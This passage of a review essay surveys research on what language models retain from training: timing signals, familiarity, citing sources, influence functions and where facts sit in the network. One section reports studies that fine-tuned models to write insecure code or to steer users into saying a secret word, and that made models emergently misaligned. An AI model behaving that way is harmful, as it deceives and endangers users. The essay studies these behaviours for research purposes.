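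The researchers kept the amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct source examples from 50 to 1,600. With more examples, the model's accuracy at choosing valid actions in new cases from the artificial worlds rose from 39.0% to 61.8%. It had to choose correctly whatever order the options appeared in, so a habit of picking the first option would not help. Accuracy at predicting the complete result of an action rose from 21% to 46%. The model also improved on 12 of the 13 planning puzzles, though by widely varying amounts.

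With 32 times as many sources and the same amount of training, each source came up about one thirty-second as often. The model learned the rules better with this greater variety and less practice on each source. Long and colleagues did not test whether the model remembered individual records, so the experiment cannot show how much of each one it retained. It does show that a model can get better at a skill with less training on each example.

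Training with too little variety produced skills that depended on the form of the training examples. A model trained only on records of 16 consecutive actions predicted the outcomes of sequences of various lengths with 64.4% accuracy. Including shorter sequences in the training raised this to 99.0%, with the same number of examples and less text. Almost all the improvement was on short sequences, and at 16 actions the two models were nearly equal. The rule for each action was the same at every length, but the first model applied it less accurately in short sequences.

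Training a model on more rules can also make it less accurate on each one. When the number of action types grew from 5 to 20, accuracy at predicting outcomes for the same five types fell from 98.7% to 47.7%. The rules may have interfered with each other, but because the amount of training was fixed, the model also had less practice with each one.

Memorising answers is a poor substitute for this kind of practice, because a model can retain the answers without learning the skill that the questions are meant to test. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues added questions from WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to the training data together with their answers. The models did no better on new WinoGrande questions and sometimes did worse. When models had trained on questions in multiple-choice form, more copies lowered their accuracy on the same questions written as sentences to complete.

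### Real text and larger models

Invented facts make experiments easier to control, but they are unlike most of what a model learns. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with up to 1 billion weights on English Wikipedia and used software to label mentions of over 7 million people, places and other subjects. Because the labels cover indirect references, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, the researchers could find the updates in which a subject came up even when the text did not name it.

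During training, these models both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones. A model has to learn a fact before it can forget it, and rare facts were often never learned. Facts were also easier to learn when the text named their subjects explicitly. Nobody assigned the frequencies at random, so common facts may have had other advantages, such as simpler wording or closer links to other knowledge. The invented passages avoid that problem but lack natural links to other knowledge.

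Facts that contradict existing knowledge, such as a metal that melts when cooled, are probably harder to learn than most real facts, as Kumaran and colleagues' revised theory would predict. We therefore can't infer from O'Neill and colleagues' figures how quickly a model would forget an ordinary news report.

Larger models kept more from their training in these experiments. One exposure had a greater effect on the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo than on the 1-billion-weight version, the larger *Hubble* models memorised text from fewer copies, and interference was weaker in the larger Pythia models. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so today's largest models may retain much more from a few exposures than these experiments suggest.

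The experiments with invented facts tested models on details such as the government of Mars or the melting point of a metal, but never on which passage contained the answer or when the model had trained on it. Bigger models would not fix this omission, because a model could answer every question correctly without any source memory. Testing for source memory requires texts whose origin or position in training the model could learn.

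## Whether a model can tell where and when it learned something

To test whether a model remembers when it learned something, researchers need to control the order of training. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about that person in pretraining. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group at a time, going through its examples five times before moving on to the next.

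Afterwards they asked about each name in a form that had not appeared in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?". They recorded the model's activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing text, and averaged them for each group. When they plotted the six averages along a suitable direction, the groups lay on a straight line in the order of training. The direction was roughly the same in four separate runs with different names, which suggests that the pretrained model already had it.

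The researchers also tested whether individual names could be told apart, since averages can line up even when the names themselves are too scattered to distinguish. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of the activations and use the total to choose between two answers. They fitted each probe on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest. The probes distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They were less accurate on groups that were next to each other in training. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", the accuracy for first against last was about 80%.

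Probes scored 50% when the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, so differences in the groups' content did not explain the result. Differences in activation size or the model's confidence did not explain it either, because probes still did far better than chance at most positions in the text when the researchers matched the names on both.

### Recency, practice and single examples

The signal does not show when the model first saw a name. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on one of the earlier groups again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. Sometimes the groups that had followed it in training moved too, and their order reversed. Training on a group 15 times instead of 5 also moved it further towards the recent end. A name that the model trained on heavily long ago might therefore look as recent as one it saw briefly near the end of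 training.

Recency and practice do not fully explain the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the six-stage model for 30 rounds on all the groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent. The probe's accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell to about 63%, mostly in the first few rounds, but stayed above chance. The researchers suggest that gradient descent does little to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the model's predictions. They leave open what exactly the signal measures.

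These tests all concerned names, and each name appeared in several examples. To look for traces of individual examples, the researchers trained another model in two stages, using different questions about the same people in each. In the first stage, the model might learn when someone was born, and in the second, what they did for a living. Probes could identify which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased this trace completely.

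A model may also be unable to use information that a probe can read. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in pretraining, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

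Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had been trained in two stages and trained it further to answer A or B when asked which stage a name came from. For names left out of this extra training, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The original examples had no stage labels, so the model must have been using traces that the two stages left behind.

This is evidence that a model can retain something about time, and it counts towards the four-part test's requirements for source or time and for use in an answer. But the model could only choose between two long stages, and only after extra training. The signal for a name does not preserve the details of any one encounter or distinguish it from the others. Ordinary pretraining leaves even less information about time, because a well-known name appears throughout a shuffled run, so there is no single stage for the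 model to report.

Models can also learn roughly when their training data ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the date when the training data ended by an average of 0.85 years. A model could learn this from how often past and future tenses occur with each year, without keeping the date of any one page.

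### Familiar names

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fitted a direction only to separate names the model had seen from names it had never seen, and found that this direction put the groups in training order. The timing signal may therefore be a finer-grained version of familiarity.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already shown that models distinguish known names from unknown ones. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To find features that respond to known names, they scored each one:

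separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Reversing the subtraction identified features for unknown names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These features affect how the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, the model refused to answer almost every question about unknown names, and also refused one about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature led it to invent facts about a player who did not exist. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports the same kind of effect in the newer Gemma-4-12B. Pushing the model's activations along a familiarity direction could raise its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%,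 or lower the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero.

Familiarity can also come in degrees. Brzezinka tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In the largest model from Bielik, a family developed for Polish, familiarity scores rose with views of a name's Wikipedia page, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation was only about 0.1 in Gemma and Qwen models of about the same size. In one Llama model, further training on Polish text raised it from 0.19 to 0.36. These results fit a signal that grows with exposure, although page views are only a rough guide to how often a name appeared in training.

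A name can be familiar to a model that has learned little else about it. Qwen3-14B's activations separated real names from invented ones, but even for the most popular tenth of the names, a strict grader accepted only 16% of the model's answers. This is similar to Mandler's example of seeing a man on a bus and finding him familiar before working out that he is the butcher.

Familiarity falls short of recollection because it reflects roughly how much exposure a model has had to something, but not what that exposure consisted of. Ten mentions of a name on ten websites might produce the same score as ten copies of one page. Someone who knew only the score could not tell which had happened or identify any of the pages. Familiarity therefore meets the requirement that a model can use what it retains, but none of the requirements about an encounter's content, distinctness, or source and time.

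Activations contain one rough kind of information about source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model had taken a name from the passage in its context or from its weights. The best probe scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains only part of this success. The distinction is like that between something you have just read and something you already knew. Such probes cannot identify a training document, because everything the model learned in training falls into the second category.

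### Teaching a model to cite its training data

If models do not retain sources by default, developers can put the sources into the training text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, made 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people. Each had an identifier built from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model on all the documents with their identifiers, then taught it to answer questions about some of the documents and cite their identifiers. When they tested it on the remaining documents, it could cite these to a reasonable extent. Varying the training text, mainly by shuffling sentences, was important for this.

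Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried this with real documents, using titles as identifiers. Their simpler method, passive indexing, puts the title after each chunk of a document during continued pretraining. Active indexing adds exercises written by language models. Some name a document and ask about its contents. Others ask a question that draws on several documents and give an answer that cites their titles. The exercises totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as much text as the documents.

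The researchers then taught the models to answer questions with citations, and let them cite only titles on the list. The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Source of the questions | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
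| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The figures for Wikipedia and web pages are weak evidence of source memory, because a citation counted as correct whenever the document supported the claim, even if the model had learned the fact elsewhere. Wikipedia titles are also easy to guess (the article about Canberra is called "Canberra"), which helps explain how a model with no indexing got 20% right. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model from OpenAI, got 23% right on Wikipedia but none on web pages or papers, although the researchers could not restrict it to titles on the list.

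The invented documents are a better test because the citation had to match the document the question came from. Huang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on these documents alone to see how many correct citations could be explained by guessing from titles. They ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity in meaning to each question and its answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. The model trained with active indexing cited the right document 46.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 55.9% when the title was easiest to guess and 40.0% when it was hardest, so it had learned many of the links between facts and titles.

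A model can memorise these links without being able to use them. With passive indexing, a model shown an entire invented document could give its title 27.0% of the time. Many more repetitions raised this to 74.6%, but slightly lowered the model's accuracy when it had only a question and its own answer, from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 95.2% with the whole document and 54.2% with the question and answer. As in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, repeating the same wording taught the model information that it could not apply in other settings.

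### Is a learned title a memory of reading the document?

The models in *Cite Pretrain* have acquired some source memory. They can often give a fact that appears only in one invented document and then name that document. This partly meets every part of the four-part test, and comes closer to meeting it than the timing signal does.

But the model learns which facts go with a document's title the same way it learns which facts go with "Canberra". Much of its practice with titles also comes from exercises that another model wrote, so it can strengthen the link between a fact and a title without processing the document again. Similarly, a pupil can name *Hamlet* as the source of "To be, or not to be" because a teacher told them, without having read or seen the play.

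If developers attached the wrong title to a document throughout training, the model would presumably learn to cite the wrong title. If they instead gave the document one title early in training and another later, a model with a record of each encounter could match each title to when it appeared. With only a general association, the model would be likely to produce either title, perhaps favouring the more recent or more frequent one. The experiments with titles did not test for this difference, and they give no reason to think that the models kept separate records. A learned title is therefore better described as a fact about a document than as a memory of reading it.

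Source labels can also affect what a model learns, whether or not it can recall them later. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more information from sources that other training examples confirmed than from sources that those examples contradicted. These results do not show that a model could later say which source a particular fact came from.

### Facts that no example stated

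A model can also learn something that was not in any one training example. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney, which puts it on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, usually narrows it down to two points. No example gave the city's real name, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away.

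The researchers trained the models on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, then asked them directly which city each name stood for. The models gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. They could also combine what they had learned about a city's identity with what they already knew, for example to choose a typical food of its country.

Each update during training may have moved the representation of "City 50337" closer to that of Paris, because this improved the model's predictions of the distances. This is likelier than the model recalling many distances when it received the question and working out the location from them, which Treutlein and colleagues think is unlikely. They put up to 200 relevant examples in GPT-3.5's context and had it answer without writing out any reasoning, and it failed. If it could not infer the city from examples in its context,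 it probably could not do so from examples it recalled. The comparison is uneven, since fine-tuning used many more examples, but going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped.

Another of their tasks involved biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers trained separate models on the two coins, and those trained on the 80% coin generally gave a higher probability to the answer 80%. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. A running average like the one McClelland and colleagues described would be enough to produce this result.

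The models learned from their training episodes in both tasks, but the tests did not require them to recall any of those episodes. The models could use the city or the bias in an answer, which meets one part of the four-part test. But they inferred the city and the bias from many examples, and neither preserves the content, distinctness or source of any single example.

### Models that describe their own training

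The same kind of learning can produce statements that sound much more like memories. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as preferring risky gambles to safe payments, but did not train them to describe this behaviour. The models could still describe it when asked.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to take gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to get a user to say a secret word. In one question, they told the first model that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way it thought that was. This model described its behaviour correctly in all of its test answers, and the insecure-code model did so in 85%. For the two secret words,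 the figures were 66% and 56%.

Bozoukov and colleagues got these results by training, in each case, only a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, which changes that layer's weights by one outer product. A single training example changes a linear layer's weights in the same form. Adding one fixed vector to the activations worked about as well. Such a vector has only a few thousand numbers, which is enough to make a model favour risk but leaves hardly any room for a record of the gambles in its training.

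A model could therefore answer the question about its fine-tuning without retaining any of the fine-tuning examples. If it now favours risky options, and the question states that somebody trained it to behave in a certain way, it can infer what the training was for. Similarly, someone who notices that they have a Scottish accent can conclude that they grew up around Scottish speakers without remembering any of the conversations.

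*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) showed that models' descriptions of themselves change as the models change. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned three versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which made the models behave harmfully in general. They then fine-tuned the same models on the right answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated their own harmfulness at an average of 0.62 after the first round and 0.14 after the second. Unmodified models rated themselves near zero.

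The ratings followed the models' current behaviour, but the smaller models remained more harmful than they rated themselves. A retrained model that remembered its training could have rated itself harmless and still reported the earlier round of wrong answers. Vaugrante and colleagues asked only about the models' present character, so the experiment cannot rule out such a memory, but it shows that a model can describe itself accurately without one.

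Researchers disagree about whether these descriptions involve introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that Betley and colleagues' result requires models to have and use privileged access to their own internals. As evidence, he points out that models can still describe a taste for risk when researchers produce it only by adding a vector.

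Other tests have found little sign of privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models to judge which sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next. They compared these answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences and words. After accounting for how similar the models were to each other, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. This does not directly refute Lindsey's argument, since Song and colleagues did not train their models to behave in new ways.

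Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that even strong models make simple mistakes about themselves. Adding a misleading statement to a maths problem changed the usual answer of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 623 to 622. When the researchers asked whether the statement would change their answer, both models predicted it would not. Training improved these predictions in three families of open models, but further tests did not consistently show that the improvement came from special access to the model's own workings.

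This dispute has limited bearing on memory, because even perfect access to a present inclination would not show how the model acquired it. All these self-descriptions meet the requirement of being usable in an answer, but they do not record what a particular training episode contained or when it happened.

Zeng and colleagues note that a correct self-report can come from internal access, from clues in the question or from general knowledge of how language models behave. The same is true of a model's reports about its training. Pretraining data include many descriptions of how developers build language models, so a model can correctly say that it trained on Wikipedia and web pages and was then fine-tuned, just as it could say this about another company's model. Like CJ's explanation of how he learned "NCP", the account may be plausible whether or not it comes from memory.

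Questions about Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random names are much harder to answer this way. The name "sjdhf" gives no clue about whether it appeared in the first or second stage, so another model could only guess.

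## Which documents shape an answer, and where facts and skills sit in the network

Training documents shape every answer a model gives, even when the model cannot identify them. Researchers with the training data can try to find out which documents mattered. The most direct way would be to delete one document, retrain the model from scratch and see how the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents is too expensive, so researchers estimate the result instead.

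### Estimating the influence of one document

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over N documents, and x is one of those documents. Now give x a small amount of extra weight, ε:

new objective = average loss + ε × L(x)

L(x) is the model's loss on x. Setting ε to 1/N is like adding a second copy of x, and setting it to −1/N is like deleting x.

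At the original weights, the average loss has a slope of zero in every direction. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(x), so the lowest point moves to wherever the two slopes cancel. The distance depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. In a steep-sided valley a small move is enough, but on nearly flat ground the weights have to go much further. The Hessian, written H, is a grid of numbers that gives the curvature for every pair of weights. The slopes cancel when:

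H × (shift in the weights) = −ε∇L(x)

The shift for each unit of extra weight is therefore −H⁻¹∇L(x). If f is the log-probability of an answer, multiplying this shift by the rate at which f changes with each weight gives the effect on the answer:

influence of x on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Suppose a model has only one weight, and raising it increases the answer's log-probability at a rate of 2 and lowers the document's loss at a rate of 0.5. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5), or 0.25. With a curvature of 0.5, the influence would be 2.

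Like Domingos's path kernel, this formula compares the gradients of two texts, but it is much more practical because it needs only the documents and the finished weights. It doesn't account for when the model trained on each document, so two identical copies of a page get the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other near the end. Researchers can score only documents they already have, so the method does not extract a list of sources from the weights.

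### What two models relied on for facts and for mathematics

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how models answer factual and mathematical questions. They studied two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion, both trained on the same data.

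The Hessian for 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues had adapted to large language models in 2023. It treats the layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature with two smaller grids, one for patterns in the layer's inputs and one for patterns in its error signals. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its full Hessian would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two grids together have 137 million.

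They made other simplifications too. They counted only the weights in feed-forward layers and treated attention as fixed. They took the answers from fine-tuned versions of the models but ignored the fine-tuning data. Scoring the entire training set for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million 512-token documents drawn from throughout pretraining.

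To test the method, researchers used it to score the documents in a smaller fine-tuning set, then removed the most influential ones and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but the result may not hold for pretraining, which involves far more data.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. Both models were given the same questions about the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations, such as 3x + 5 = 20. The models wrote out their working, and Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models usually got right.

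The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01% of the sample. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. Some of the influential documents stated the fact in Spanish or Portuguese, so the models could use a fact learned in one language to answer in another. The sample covered only a small part of the training data, so it may not have included the pages from which the models learned the remaining answers.

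For the reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer only twice with the smaller model, both times by combining steps from separate documents, and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, though, the sample did contain the result of at least one step, in documents outside the top 500. A page stating that 7 − 4 = 3 was in the training data but had little influence when the model worked out (7 − 4) × 7.

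Documents that demonstrated a method had more influence. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. One was JavaScript that found the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice exercise. The same documents tended to help with many slope questions, whatever the numbers were. Ruis and colleagues correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions, and found clear positive correlations between many questions of the same mathematical type but none between most pairs of factual questions.

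Similar wording could produce such correlations, since all the slope questions look alike. So the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared, though some of the original correlation seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

The models also relied less on each document when reasoning than when recalling facts. For the same amount of generated information, the total influence of the sampled documents was usually lower for reasoning, and it varied less from question to question. We would expect this if a skill comes from many interchangeable examples, while a fact depends on the few pages that state it. If the blog post about melons had been missing from the training data, the model could have learned to solve equations from thousands of other exercises.

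One finding fits this picture less well. In the larger model, the most influential documents accounted for a greater share of total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also say the result may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most extreme result was unrelated to that question.

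### Doubts about influence rankings

Because the sample left out most of the training data, Ruis and colleagues considered whether the models had instead taken their reasoning from rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely for problems as simple as subtracting small numbers. The influential documents they did find were also clearly relevant, but the researchers describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

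A more general problem, described in *Under the Influence* (2026), is that a document may rank highly because it and the question share a feature that merely tends to occur alongside the property of interest. A page about slopes, for example, might rank highly because it contains step-by-step working. To test for this, the researchers split a training corpus into documents with a chosen property and a base corpus without it. They then know which documents could have taught the property and can check whether influence functions find them.

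Retraining remains the best way to check estimates of influence, but it takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and checking the results by retraining took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several methods of tracing influence and finds that relying on one type may give an incomplete view. It also warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset.

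These doubts matter most for claims about particular documents. A high influence score, on its own, is weak evidence that a model's answer came from a given article. The contrast between facts and procedures is better supported, because it is based on patterns across many questions and millions of documents.

### How a feed-forward layer recalls a fact

Influence functions estimate which training documents shape an answer. Researchers also look inside the trained network for the places where it recalls a fact. Language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer updates this list by adding to its numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately.

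A feed-forward layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, which it compares with the token's current list x, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the list in proportion to the match:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

The number aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and g is a simple function that suppresses most weak matches. In 2021 Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy proposed that these layers work as key-value memories. They found that keys responded to patterns people could recognise in the training text, and values, especially in later layers, favoured tokens likely to come next.

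The dual form of a trained layer also has keys and values, but each key is the input from one training example. In Geva and colleagues' account, the keys and values are the weights themselves, so each one combines contributions from many training examples.

In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most in recalling a fact. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the numbers representing the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original numbers in one part of the network at a time. Restoring them at the subject's last token in the middle layers often brought the answer back, and the feed-forward layers there contributed much of this effect.

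Together with later work by Geva and other colleagues, this suggests a route that a model might follow for the prompt "Australia's capital is":

1. At the token "Australia", feed-forward layers match the name and add information about the country to the token's list. This might include its continent, its main language and its capital.
2. Attention brings information from the word "capital" to the final token, "is", which indicates what kind of answer should follow.
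3. In later layers, attention at "is" picks out the information about the capital from Australia's list and copies it over.
4. The last layer turns the result into a score for every possible next token, and "Canberra" gets the highest.

The route from the country and the type of question to the answer does not include the page that taught the model about Canberra, so it would work the same way if the model had learned the fact from an atlas or a quiz. The model could recall a source by the same route only if it had learned the source as another attribute, as the models in *Cite Pretrain* did when they learned to link facts to titles.

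### Can a fact have a location?

Meng and colleagues used their findings to edit facts by adding a single outer product to one feed-forward layer. The model then gave the new answer even when they reworded the question, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2023. They found that the layer where restoring the numbers had the greatest effect was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit, and that edits often worked just as well in other layers. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can change an answer, but it doesn't show that only that layer held the answer.

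More recent work also suggests that a fact involves many parts of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many individual neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In an open model with 8 billion weights, for example, one neuron raises the score of the name "John". It helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two facts are unrelated apart from the shared name, and neither is located in this neuron.

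### Separating recitation from reasoning

Even if facts share many parts of the network, they can be partly separated from skills. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found this separation in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by looking at the curvature of the loss, which also appears in influence functions.

When a model has memorised a passage word for word, a small change to its weights in certain directions can ruin its prediction of that passage. The loss on the passage is therefore sharply curved in those directions. Different passages depend on different directions, so this curvature mostly disappears when averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and zero for 999 other texts, while another has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000. The average curvature is 0.1 in the first direction and 2 in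 the second. Directions that matter for general abilities therefore have a higher average curvature than those that matter for recitation.

Merullo and colleagues measured average curvature in OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, over about 20 million tokens of text. They used K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds. For each grid of weights they studied, K-FAC gives a set of components, each the outer product of an input pattern and an output pattern, and ranks them from most curved to flattest. As expected, memorised passages activated the flatter components more strongly than ordinary text did, and the most curved components less strongly. In one layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input patterns 23% more strongly than ordinary text did.

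The researchers then removed the flatter components from the neurons' keys in three of the model's 32 layers. Before the edit, the model could continue nearly all of a set of memorised passages exactly; afterwards, it could continue only 3.4% of them. The edit also reduced its recall of a set of famous historical quotations to 16.1%, although the researchers had not used any quotations to design it. After an earlier method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off, the model could still recite 60% of the quotations.

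The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees:

| Task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the context | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still find an answer in a passage it was given, but it was worse at recalling facts from its weights. Its recall of common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. Recall fell most for the rarest types, with accuracy on companies' chief executives dropping by 78%. This suggests that a widely used fact depends on the same kind of shared component as a general ability, while a rare fact depends on components that the model uses for few other texts.

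The damage to mathematics mostly affected calculation. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. It then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised the answers to sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that only arithmetic uses. Ruis and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, since documents that stated the result of a step were rarely influential. But the two studies used different models, and a sum such as 7 − 4 appears on so many pages that each page may have had little influence even if the model memorised the result.

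The edit also did some general damage, raising the average loss on ordinary text from about 2.95 to 3.13. The researchers warn that memorised text may resurface after further training, so they do not claim to have erased it. The edit separates recitation from other abilities in bulk but does not sort the removed components by passage, so those components alone would not provide a list of the texts that the model could no longer recite.

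### One store or two?

How well a fact or skill survived the edit seems to depend on how widely the model uses the components behind it. The results do not fit the idea of separate stores for facts and skills, because the edit damaged arithmetic, a skill, more than factual recall, and the most common facts survived about as well as logical reasoning. Rare facts and exact calculation rely more on specialised components and less on the shared ones that support common facts and general reasoning.

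Recalling a fact also requires a skill. In Zucchet and colleagues' models, recall of every fact about a person relied on the same learned attention patterns. Training that damaged those patterns could make many facts unavailable at once without changing the feed-forward weights that hold the associations.

A model can learn some skills without learning facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract procedures, using data that a few lines of code could describe, helped them learn natural language, code and informal mathematics later. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that such training produces useful structure in different parts of the network, depending on the task. These results are good evidence that skills can be learned separately, but they don't show that skills and facts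 stay separate. Both papers suggest that ordinary training mixes the two, and propose using abstract data to teach reasoning first. The 2026 experiments used models of up to 1.3 billion weights, so the benefits may differ at larger sizes.

The evidence therefore suggests that facts and skills rely on overlapping weights, with some specialisation. The comparison with human patients is misleading here because H.M.'s surgery damaged one memory system and spared another, whereas researchers have found no similar boundary in language models. A narrow edit can damage facts more than logic, but it also damages arithmetic.

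### How mixed is a neuron?

Researchers disagree about how thoroughly a network mixes unrelated material in its neurons. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together.

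In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this apparent mixing came from poor tools and explanations. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish the earlier view, now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. Many modern neurons can have positive or negative activations, which may serve different purposes, and each side is called a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

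Cammarata attributes much of the remaining variety to "recursive generalisation", the growth of a neuron's role during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated functions.

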